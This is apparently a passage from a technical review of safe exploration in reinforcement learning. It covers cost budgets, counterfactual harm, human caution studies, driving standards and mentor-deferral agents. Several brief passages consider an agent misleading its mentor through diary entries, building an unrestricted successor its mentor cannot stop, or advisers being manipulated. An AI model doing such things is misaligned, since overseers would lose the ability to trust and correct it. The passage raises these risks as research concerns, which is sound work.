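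Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires a model with reliable uncertainty estimates and an environment that changes smoothly with the agent's state and actions. The careful policy must also stay within the budget in every environment the agent initially considers possible. These assumptions largely replace the assumption in earlier theories that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

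In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the careful policy, SOOPER kept its measured average costs within the limits throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within them. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real track to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its careful policy and stayed within its cost limit during learning.

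This is good evidence that a cautious policy can support useful exploration outside a simulator. But the agent is reset before each episode, and the guarantee applies to average cost, so a single run may exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn without resets and how to guarantee that the agent avoids particular states with high probability. These gaps are tolerable for a car that can hit a tyre and try again, but they are the main difficulties for a machine that would be beyond repair after its first serious collision.

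### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

A cap also depends on what the designers count as harm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare the outcome of an action with the outcome the same person would have had under a reference action. An action a harms a patient if it leaves her worse off than the reference a′ would have. For patients in condition x, the harm rate is

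HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a, and a higher number is better. A related measure, the harm value, also includes how much worse the outcome is.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but the harm rate is one half because the patient would have done better on medication in half the cases. If all four have surgery the first time and medication the second, the total falls to 29 and the harm rate falls to one quarter. An agent that looked only at the total would miss that gaining the last point doubles the harm rate.

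The agent can subtract β times the harm rate from each outcome, where β is a penalty the designers choose, or it can maximize outcomes subject to a cap on harm. Li and colleagues show that for a given β, a suitable cap leads to the same best policy. Even so, designers may find it easier to say how many patients they are willing to harm than to set a penalty for each patient harmed.

They tested the penalty on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly records. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β set to 5 and each patient's two possible outcomes assumed to be uncorrelated, the harm rate fell to 8% and the outcome fell by about a sixth, to 5.11. This safer policy still did better on both measures than the treatments in the original data, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

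The comparison improves on both reversibility and a count of bad outcomes because it allows a surgeon to remove an appendix if the patient would have been worse off otherwise, and it doesn't count a meteorite strike against a car if the meteorite would have struck anyway. But nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes under both treatments. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and its result, and choose a value for ρ, the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes.

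The choice of ρ can greatly change the estimated harm rate. Suppose surgery has an average outcome of 6 and medication 5, and each varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. Under the bell-curve model that Li and colleagues use, the harm rate of surgery is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 1. The same records are consistent with all three values of ρ. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, and in the HIV data the penalty reduced estimated harm at each of the three they tried.

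The method has two further limits as a standard for exploration. It learns from existing records, so it can't estimate the harm of an action that nobody has tried. It also compares outcomes one step at a time, so it can miss harm that comes later. A rover that drives into a crater and can never get out may still collect as many samples that afternoon as it would have on the rim, and by this measure it would have done no harm.

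## Human caution as the standard

Setting a required chance of return, a penalty for failure or a cap on risk means choosing a number. An obvious way to choose it is to use human caution as a guide, since people explore a dangerous world and mostly survive. But "as cautious as a human" can mean as cautious as people typically are, as a careful and competent person would be, or as informed people would want this particular agent to be.

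Suppose a delivery robot comes to an icy footbridge. Most couriers walk across with a hand on the rail, and a few fall each winter. A careful courier tests the ice with one foot and takes the long way round if it is slippery. Informed people would also consider the robot and what is below the bridge. They may want a 200-kilogram robot to go round every time if there is a playground below. But if nobody ever walks underneath, they may let a light, cheap robot test the ice more boldly than any courier should.

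### How cautious people are in experiments

*Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018) analyses two experiments in which people searched for high rewards while avoiding any below a threshold. Schulz and some of the same colleagues first reported the experiments in *Better safe than sorry* (2016).

In the first experiment, 61 people chose among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions tended to give similar rewards. Participants started each round knowing one safe position and then had up to ten choices, but a reward below a threshold ended the round, so they could earn nothing more in it. The share of positions below the threshold ranged from 55% to 80% across six groups. In the second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 121 squares, and only five of their ten rounds had a threshold.

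Schulz and colleagues compared people's choices with an algorithm that predicts the reward at each option from the rewards found nearby. The algorithm counts an option as safe if the prediction minus three standard deviations is above the threshold. Among the safe options, it identifies those that might be best and those whose results might show that more options are safe. The table gives the factor by which each property multiplied the odds that a participant chose an option.

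| Property of the option | Line | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Possibly the best | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Might enlarge the safe set | 0.6 | 1.1 |

People stayed with safe and promising options and did little to find out what else was safe. When there was a threshold, the rule that best predicted their choices on the grid was to maximize the probability of staying above it:

Pr(reward ≥ θ) = Φ((μ − θ)/σ)

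Here θ is the threshold, μ the predicted reward, σ its standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If θ = 5, a familiar option with μ = 7 and σ = 1 has a 98% chance of being safe, while an unfamiliar one with μ = 9 and σ = 4 has an 84% chance. An agent following the rule picks the familiar option, even though the unfamiliar one has a higher predicted reward.

This caution often helped. On the grid, people scored higher in rounds with a threshold than in rounds without one, apparently because without one they wandered into low-scoring areas. But a simulated player that followed the fitted rule explored more than people did, scored less at first and was slightly ahead from the ninth choice onwards.

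People's caution also didn't seem to depend on the amount of danger. On the line, the groups with the most positions below the threshold searched no closer to known points than the other groups did. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may become equally cautious whenever there is a threshold. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

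A failure in these games cost a few cents, which players could make up in the next round. Studies that simulate physical danger have mixed results. In *Using computer games to explore foraging-predation trade-offs and spatial learning in humans*, players under threat from a predator hid for longer and visited fewer patches of food, but the threat didn't change how they switched between patches. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, threatened participants switched between options more than the controls but performed worse, perhaps because they switched on impulse. In *The diminishing returns of distance* (Howlett, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), 40 adults gathered resources near a virtual wolf. The further they already were from the wolf, the less they valued an extra step away.

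*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes a virtual-reality task in which 28 people had to approach or withdraw from cues that carried different risks of pain. Its model includes a built-in tendency to withdraw, which strengthens when outcomes are hard to predict and weakens as the person learns. This tendency protects beginners but sometimes makes them withdraw when they should have approached.

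An agent trained to match typical human caution would therefore copy behaviour that varies with the task and is sometimes plainly mistaken. The studies are more useful for describing people than for deciding how much risk to allow an agent.

### Timid mice and what they never learn

An experiment with mice shows that individuals also differ greatly. Akiti and colleagues put a harmless new object near a corner of a familiar arena and let 26 mice explore it. All of them first approached nose first, with the tail safely behind. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) class 12 of the mice as brave because they switched to a confident approach and later lost interest. The five intermediate mice also switched but kept visiting at about the same rate, and the nine timid mice never switched.

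Shen and Dayan model each mouse as a Bayesian planner that weighs the appeal of the object against the danger of an imagined predator. The estimated chance of detection after τ steps at the object is

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)…(1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the added danger of staying one step longer. If θ₂ and θ₃ are both 0.2, a two-step visit carries a risk of 0.2 and a three-step visit a risk of 0.36. Enough safe two-step visits can bring θ₂ close to zero, but the three-step visit still looks 20% risky, because only longer visits test θ₃.

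The brave mice in the model begin with uncertain beliefs, so a few uneventful visits persuade them to stay longer, which teaches them more. The timid mice begin with firmer and more pessimistic beliefs about long visits. After ten short visits, their estimate of the danger has hardly changed and their curiosity is depleted. It recovers while they are away, so they keep returning briefly, but they don't stay long enough to discover that the object is harmless. The model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, but this might take a very long time, and the experiment was too short to test it. They resemble Kosoy's paranoid agent, which never learns that it can lift its arm because it never tries.

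A mouse may also stay away because it is averse to risk. Shen and Dayan represent this with conditional value at risk, so that a mouse judges a visit by the average of its worst outcomes. They couldn't separate risk aversion from pessimistic beliefs. Of the two, only differences in belief could reproduce the whole range of behaviour on their own.

For example, suppose a visit is worth 1 if no predator comes and −10 if one does. One mouse estimates the risk at 12% and averages over all outcomes, which gives −0.32. Another estimates it at 5% but averages over only the worst half of outcomes, where a predator comes 10% of the time. This gives −0.1, so both mice stay away. If both learn that the risk is really 5%, the first starts visiting because its average rises to 0.45, but the second still stays away.

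When designers copy human caution from records of behaviour, the records may fit a pessimist and a risk-averse person equally well. An agent built on the wrong interpretation will behave differently from the person as soon as it learns more.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of automated driving have turned a human standard into a testable one. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver. The system has to avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds, the braking builds up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.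 At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels 19 metres before it begins to slow.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer with the vehicles than without them. The government explained in a 2022 policy paper that the "careful and competent" standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to write the principles.

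Much of this would be useful for judging exploration. The comparison is with what the model driver would have done in the same situation, so luck doesn't count. The car is excused only for events that weren't foreseeable, which includes being hit by a meteorite but not a child running out on a street where children live. An inspector can also calculate the answer without asking what the car's designers believed.

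But the model driver only reacts to dangers that other people create. She never has to decide whether to try something in order to learn from it. Her reaction times come from measurements of many drivers in familiar situations, but nobody has measured how a competent person performs an action that no one has tried. The test also applies to a finished system, so it sets no limit on the harm the system may do while it learns.

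English law does not excuse a learner driver's inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, even though she was too inexperienced to meet it. This rule is tolerable for learners because an instructor sits beside them and an insurer pays for the damage, but neither helps with damage that money can't repair.

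A standard for exploration would have to be based on a careful experimenter rather than a careful driver. She would look for safer ways to learn the same thing, begin where a mistake does little damage, and stop when a result surprised her. An inspector could check whether she had done these things from a record of the trials, even if no one had performed the final experiment before.

### What informed people would approve

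Designers can also ask people what they would accept from the agent. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* takes this approach with a simulated island, later rebuilt as an arena for a real robot. The agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for entering the water, which ends the attempt. Hypothetical questions suit dangerous cases because people can answer them without the agent entering the water.

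People's answers depend on what they know. Suppose a path along the shore saves five steps, but the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into the water. Slipping would lose it about 100 points, counting the lost prize, so the expected loss is 1 point and the shortcut is worth taking. Someone who sees only the points should approve, but someone who knows that the water would destroy the only robot, or that the robot carries a patient's medicine, may refuse. To count as informed, a person therefore has to know the real consequences and not just the agent's score.

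The standard may also have to cover things that few people understand. Taylor pointed out that a person who makes sensible decisions alone may not make them when an AI is changing the world around her. For example, if the AI is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, a person who doesn't know how reactors work can't judge the next step. Kosoy suggested that people and the AI keep a diary of their reasoning, so that a careful person would not build the reactor without an explanation, and neither would an AI that learned from her. This helps only if the explanation is honest and she can follow it.

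One advantage of approval over the careful-driver standard is that people can adapt it to an agent with an unusual body or job. But the result depends on whom the designers ask. Theorists often avoid this by choosing one trusted mentor and proving guarantees relative to that mentor's policy.

### Why people avoid traps

All three readings assume that human caution works. Humanity has survived so far, but people disagree about how much caution contributed to that.

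Human caution comes partly from inherited knowledge. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes how animals begin life with fears and defensive reflexes that guide them before they have learned anything. Fear of new things, for instance, works like a pessimistic first estimate. Animals also learn by watching others make mistakes, which is far safer than making the same mistakes. People can also draw on their parents' warnings about hot stoves and on what earlier generations wrote down.

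Small children show how much this protection matters. A toddler left to explore freely would soon investigate electrical sockets, moving cars and poisonous plants. Adults stop her, so her childhood is not evidence that human exploration is safe without supervision. An agent that copied only her curiosity would lack that supervision.

Kosoy accepts that parents and culture guide people towards safe exploration, but thinks this doesn't explain how humanity as a whole, which had no teacher, explored safely. She argues that the world has been fairly forgiving. A single person or small group could hardly do anything that would permanently damage everyone, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual thing at once. Human history then resembles learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. When someone dies from eating the wrong mushroom, others remember which mushroom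 it was. Kosoy extends the argument to evolution, which has produced new species for billions of years, none of which destroyed all life.

Taylor gives more credit to foresight. She cites chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray gases that damage the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody has at birth or could discover alone in a lifetime, so she thinks individual lives are the wrong unit for explaining how civilizations avoid traps. Kosoy replies that accumulating knowledge from one life to the next is what learning across episodes means. She adds that CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity, and that people acted only after some damage was visible.

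The history partly supports each of them. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The international treaty followed in 1987, when the damage was plain. Foresight started the response, but people also had time to finish it.

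Kosoy hoped that people learn about each danger before they reach it, and she tried to make this idea precise. She proposed a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the one before: evolution, then humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups. Each learner inherits what the earlier ones found out. The world is favourable if the first learner rarely falls into traps and each later one, with the knowledge it inherits, also rarely does. Taylor objected that once learners can think, they should steer the future by thinking instead of relying on trial and error.

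They came closer when Taylor named features of the world that help people avoid traps, such as the fact that most effects stay local and fade. Kosoy took these to mean that people can in effect reverse most changes, as long as nobody pushes the world too hard towards some goal. If she is right, human caution has worked partly because human power was limited. We can then learn little from its record about how well the same caution would work for a much more powerful agent, or for people with much more powerful tools.

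### When the agent is unlike a person

Human caution is adapted to a body that can die only once, so it may not suit a robot that faces different risks. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes a simulated agent that tried only to maximize its reward, in an environment where certain states ended the episode for good. After 500,000 episodes of trial and error, the agent weighed losses more heavily than gains, played safe in some states and took desperate gambles in others, much as psychologists have long described people doing. The simulation doesn't prove that people acquired these habits in the same way, but a robot that copied them without facing the same kind of ruin might be timid or reckless for no reason.

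Bodily needs change human caution from hour to hour. Mahajan and Seymour report work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger or thirst suppressed lasting pain, so that an injured animal could find food. A warehouse robot that learned from tired and hungry workers would copy the changes in their behaviour without having the needs that justified them.

How cautious an agent needs to be also depends on how fast it reacts and thinks. The model driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car that takes 0.15 seconds would have 17 more metres in which to stop, so it might reasonably follow other cars more closely. Some human caution is also a way to save thought. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people usually chose to learn about the options they were least sure of, but turned to familiar ones when overall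 uncertainty was especially high. It interprets the switch as a way to limit deliberation. A machine that can compare thousands of options in a second has less need for this kind of caution.

The most dangerous mismatch between humans and agents is in knowledge. A local courier crosses a footbridge at full speed because she knows that the sun melts the ice on it by nine. A robot that copies her speed without knowing this may cross before dawn, while the bridge is still icy. Similarly, people can safely try an unfamiliar dish because they know enough about kitchens to be confident that it won't poison them, even if they don't know whether they will like it. An agent may lack such background knowledge even where its behaviour looks human.

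Designers could instead copy the risk the courier accepts and let the robot make its own estimate of how dangerous the ice is. If she accepts one fall in 10,000 crossings, the robot may accept the same risk, and it would wait when it was unsure. This also lets an agent that knows more than people act more boldly. But the designers would have to separate the courier's attitude to risk from her beliefs, which Shen and Dayan couldn't do for the mice. The designers would also have to correct for the difference between her body and the robot's.

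### One policy, many copies

Suppose a careful person may reasonably try a new way of storing batteries at a risk of 1 in 100,000 of starting a fire. If a company installs the same policy in a million robots and each tries the method once, it should expect about ten fires. The expected number of fires alone doesn't make the policy unreasonable, because a million people who each tried the method would also cause about ten.

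Copies tend to make the same mistake, unlike people, who store batteries in different ways and notice different warning signs. If every robot shares one flaw, like the helicopters with the same faulty part, they may all start fires at once, more than any fire service could handle. Kosoy's forgiving world depended partly on people rarely trying the same unusual thing at the same time, but a software update can make a million machines do so overnight. Shen and Dayan suggest that a population may benefit from having both bold and timid members, because the timid can watch what happens to the bold. Identical copies acting at the same moment don't have this protection.

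The difference is greatest when one failure harms everyone. If each trial had a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently poisoning a region's only water supply, a large enough benefit might justify a single trial. A million independent trials would almost certainly poison it, even though each robot was as careful as the person. The British Act's second aim, safer roads overall, partly addresses such cases because it covers the total effect as well as the single vehicle.

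It is fairer to compare the agent with a careful person who knows that a million others will make the same choice. She would want to know the total risk, whether the failures would happen together, and whether all those trials were necessary. People have to repeat many experiments because they can't copy what another person has learned. Every new driver has to feel a car slide on snow for herself, but if robots can share their records, one may be able to do the trial for all of them.

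## Asking for help or abstaining

A learning agent can leave the risky part of exploring to a mentor its designers trust, either a person or an existing program. The agent should not try by itself anything that no trusted mentor would do. When its experience doesn't show it what to do, it should ask the mentor or abstain by taking a default action known to be safe.

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant has often watched an operator open valve 3. Under normal conditions, the robot may open valve 3 too. It must not open valve 9, which no operator ever touches, however good its reasons seem. If the pressure is far above anything on record, the robot should ask before opening even valve 3, because the operator opened it under different conditions.

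A mentor who acts in the agent's place doesn't have to recognize danger in the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might approve such a sequence if an agent proposed it. In that case, a mentor who takes over is safer than one who only blocks bad proposals. Where a mentor can spot risky actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking because it interrupts the agent less.

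### Mentee and the decision to defer

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee starts with one prior over all computable environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. On each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or hands control to the mentor, which is its only deliberate way of exploring.

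How often it defers depends on how much it expects to learn, measured by how far its probabilities will move. If Mentee thinks two mentor policies are equally likely and the next move will reveal which is right, it expects to gain one bit of information. If it is already 99% sure of one of them, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits. The probability of deferring is the sum of

1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × G(m, k)/m)

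over every length m = 1, 2, 3, … and every k from 0 to m − 1. Here G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by following the mentor for m steps, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The fractions in front add up to 1, so the total can't exceed 1. Half of this weight goes to single steps, a sixth to two-step stretches and a twelfth to three-step stretches.

The formula includes past expectations because some facts, such as what lies at the end of a corridor, can be learned only after several steps. If Mentee used only its current expectation, its chance of deferring might drop to zero when the mentor was halfway down the corridor. Including what seemed worth learning a few steps earlier means the mentor continues to have a chance of reaching the end.

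Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have some prior probability, that the priors contain a finite amount of uncertainty, and that the horizon of their agent, Mentee, stays bounded. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would keep gaining information forever, but there is only a finite amount to gain. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it accurately predicts what would happen if it followed the mentor's policy or its own, so it would switch if its own policy were worse.

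Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee can still be met by an agent that has driven itself off a cliff, because it compares Mentee only with what the mentor could achieve from the same position. Mentee can also take actions the mentor has not taken. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, and they acknowledge that it may generalize badly and destroy itself while using what it knows.

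In the grid with traps, Mentee beat the three asymptotically optimal designs. It also earned a higher average reward than its mentor, a program that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. This shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. But the test was favourable, because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and Mentee's prior covered exactly the kind of mentor it had, one that picks at random among a set of permitted directions in each cell.

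### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy restricts both how the agent explores and what it does alone. On each round, the agent either acts on its own or delegates. If it delegates, an adviser chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and the new state.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means that in every state she never takes an action that loses long-run value, and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. An adviser with ε at 0.01 may waste almost all her time, as long as she never does lasting damage and does the right thing at least occasionally.

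The agent starts with N hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a policy the adviser would follow in it. For each interval, it picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and plans the best policy for it. The agent takes a planned action only if the adviser might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

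The two-button panel shows why this works. Under one hypothesis, A is the good button and the adviser never presses B. Under the other, B is the good button and she never presses A. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates, and the adviser presses the good one. For this to work, the agent only needs to know that its adviser is sane.

The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Otherwise a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate indefinitely. The agent may occasionally discard the true hypothesis, and Kosoy's bound includes a term for that risk.

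Kosoy proves that the agent's loss in value is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), once γ is close enough to 1. The number of delegations typically grows like 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss falls to a tenth and the agent asks for help about ten times as many times in total, but on a much smaller share of steps. The loss is counted from the start of the agent's life, so unlike the loss in Mentee's guarantee, it includes the value lost if the agent falls into a trap.

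The stronger guarantee holds only in a much simpler, finite world. The bound on the loss also grows a little faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so doubling N nearly triples the bound. Cohen and colleagues couldn't rely on remembering the mentor's actions in each state, because their environments may never return to the same state.

### When an answer carries over to new cases

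An agent whose situations never repeat exactly has to apply the mentor's answers to similar cases. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can do this and can ask a limited number of questions. Its payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

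The negative result is that, in general, an agent must ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This is easiest to see when the mentor's rule has no pattern. Suppose a warehouse robot has to decide which crates to lift, and the right decision for each crate is unrelated to all earlier ones. Even after a thousand answers, the robot knows nothing about the next crate. It must ask again or guess, and if every guess carries some fixed risk of catastrophe, enough guesses will almost certainly cause one.

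The robot can ask far less often if the mentor follows a simple rule. Suppose she lifts every crate below some weight and leaves every heavier one. The robot then needs to ask only when a crate's weight falls between the heaviest it knows she would lift and the lightest it knows she would leave. If the weights are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the chance that crate number t falls in this gap is at most about 2/t. The robot would ask fewer than 20 questions on average over its first 10,000 crates, and it would never have to guess. But someone choosing the crates could force a question every time by always picking a weight inside the gap, so a guarantee has to restrict either the inputs or the rules the mentor might follow.

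Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent with a mentor can make both its regret and its rate of asking for help approach zero, even when mistakes can be catastrophic, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when no mistake is catastrophic. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to environments with states, where an action also affects the situations the agent meets later. Under standard assumptions from online learning, their algorithm's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even when some changes are irreversible.

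These results depend on the agent being able to tell which cases are similar. Two crates may look alike and weigh the same, though only one contains glass. If the robot measures only weight, it will apply the mentor's answer about one crate to the other without asking again.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is averse to anything new. The agent is a pessimistic variant of AIXI, so its prior covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After earning good rewards for a long time, the agent therefore expects that a change could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

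If the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will receive −L on every later step, its value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

If L is 999, a p of only 0.2% lowers this to −1, the level at which Ebtekar and Cohen require the agent to hand over.

The agent can assign 0.2% to such a disaster even though it has never seen a negative reward. The argument resembles the one about the robot at the top of the stairs, with hell in place of heaven. For any event E that has not yet happened, such as the opening of valve 9, the prior includes a world that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Its program is the true world's program plus a description of E, so if the description is short, this world's prior probability is only moderately lower than the true world's. Nothing the agent sees before E can count against this world. The agent can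 ignore this possibility only as long as valve 9 stays shut.

The agent hands control to a mentor under two triggers. The safety trigger fires when the value of the agent's best policy is −1 or below, and gives a mentor control for that step. The random trigger fires with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and gives a mentor, chosen at random if there are several, control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The agent needs the random trigger because it is too cautious to discover new strategies alone. Kosoy's paranoid agent, for example, never lifts its arm, but if a mentor sometimes lifted it, the agent could see that nothing terrible happens.

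Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are close to those of its best mentor or better. They also prove a safety result, that the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. The mentor therefore doesn't need a list of catastrophes. It is enough that she never causes one and that a short enough program could recognize it.

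Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that designers need, so 30 extra bits multiply it by about a billion. A bigger L also makes the agent ask for help more often. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of safety handovers by L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 690,000 steps. The actual number may be much lower, and the bound doesn't grow with the agent's running time.

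The random turns are also more frequent than Ebtekar and Cohen's phrase "vanishing frequency" might suggest. With their theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, these turns alone would put a mentor in control for most of the first million steps.

| Step | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | About 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | About 26% |
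| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | About 4% |

Designers could choose a gentler schedule, but they would need a new proof of performance. No computer can run the agent as defined, but Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it. They say that only experiments will show whether the tradeoff between safety and performance is acceptable.

The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If a task requires something no mentor can do, the agent's restrictions may prevent it from doing the task too. The agent might also build a successor without those restrictions, and a mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

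### What the mentor has to know

Taylor's nuclear reactor example is also an objection to delegation. She asked Kosoy why anyone should assume an adviser can avoid catastrophic actions, when doing so might require understanding much of the AI's reasoning.

Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and traced it to hidden information. An agent's actions depend on its internal state as well as on the history that others can see. A mentor who takes over halfway through doesn't have that state, even if the agent has so far behaved exactly as she would have. A surgeon who takes over an operation faces the same difficulty if nobody tells her why her colleague made the last cut.

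Kosoy's proposed diary would record this hidden state and count as part of the environment. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency, the ability to see why a system acts as it does. Kosoy replied that designers wouldn't have to build in transparency separately, because it would follow from imitating a careful mentor.

Kosoy suggested assuming, for the mathematics, that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world. That assumption looks fragile because the diary is useful only if the mentor acts on what she reads, so an agent could steer her by writing misleading entries. Kosoy hadn't formally analyzed the idea when she proposed it.

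The guarantees depend heavily on whether the mentor stays safe in situations the agent has created. Kosoy's adviser has to be sane in every state, including states that only the agent would have reached. A driver who is safe when she starts the journey herself may crash if she takes the wheel at 150 kilometres per hour. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise say that researchers must study whether mentors can stay safe when they take over in situations that other policies have created.

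Tests can't settle some uncertainties in time. When Taylor objected that long-term predictions can't be checked easily, Kosoy agreed that the AI must then rely on what it learned from its adviser, which is effectively human judgement. In her earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers advisers who have beliefs about the world instead of knowledge. If those beliefs are as reliable as the agent supposes, an agent that plans far enough ahead does about as well as the best policy given those beliefs. But if the adviser mistakenly believes that the bad room is the good one, the agent may follow her into it.

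### Mentors who make mistakes

The same essay allows the adviser to err, as long as she is more careful when more is at stake. In Kosoy's example, one action does irreversible damage, one does nothing and one gives a reward of 1. An adviser who avoids the first action but only slightly prefers the third to the second gets about half the possible reward. An agent can watch which action she takes most often, then take it every time and get nearly the maximum reward.

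A parameter β describes how closely the adviser's choices follow the value of each action. For a horizon of t steps, the agent delegates to the adviser when every action it could take alone has an expected loss above 1/(β × t^(1/3)). Over those t steps, the agent therefore loses at most about t^(2/3)/β by acting alone. It delegates on about t^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/β each time, which adds another t^(2/3)/β or so. The total loss shrinks to zero as t grows only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

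This makes an odd demand on the adviser. With t at 1,000 and β at 100, she has to pull the rewarding lever only about 10% more often than the idle one, but her chance of pulling the fatal lever must be around e^(−100), or 4 in 10^44, a level of reliability no person has. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* itself calls its assumptions about the adviser unrealistically strong.

Suppose a human mentor makes a fatal mistake on one in every 10,000 steps she takes. If an agent defers to her on 6.7% of steps, as Mentee did, she acts 6,700 times in 100,000 steps and has about a 49% chance of causing a disaster. That risk is much lower than if she acted on every step, but it is still high.

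An agent can also learn to repeat an adviser's mistake that did no immediate harm. If the adviser overtakes once on a blind bend without crashing, Kosoy's agent drops every hypothesis in which a sane adviser would never do that. It may then consider overtaking there safe and do it every day. The handcuffs protect better against an occasional slip. If L is 1,000 times the level that the safety result requires, the event has to happen 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it.

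Someone could also manipulate the adviser, replace her or tamper with the channel that carries her decisions. Kosoy's essay covers such corruption if the agent can avoid it for a long time without giving up much value. The adviser must also be so averse to corruption that she acts as though the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy considers this second condition much too strong, since by the time corruption occurs the agent may have learned enough to manage without her.

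### The cost of asking

Even a perfect mentor has limited time. If a million robots each ask 20 questions a day, and each question takes a minute to answer, answering them takes more than 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Sharing answers among robots would reduce the work, but only for questions that many robots ask.

Designers can add a penalty for each delegation, and Kosoy writes that the result extends easily to this case. Mentee accounts for the burden of asking less directly: it asks more often when it expects to learn more, even if the knowledge won't improve its decisions. If its mentor takes a different route to the same place each morning, Mentee may use her time to learn this habit, even though it has no effect on Mentee's rewards.

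Sometimes an agent also can't wait for an answer. A car at 60 kilometres per hour covers 167 metres while a remote operator takes ten seconds to look at the road and answer, so the car has to be able to do something safe in the meantime.

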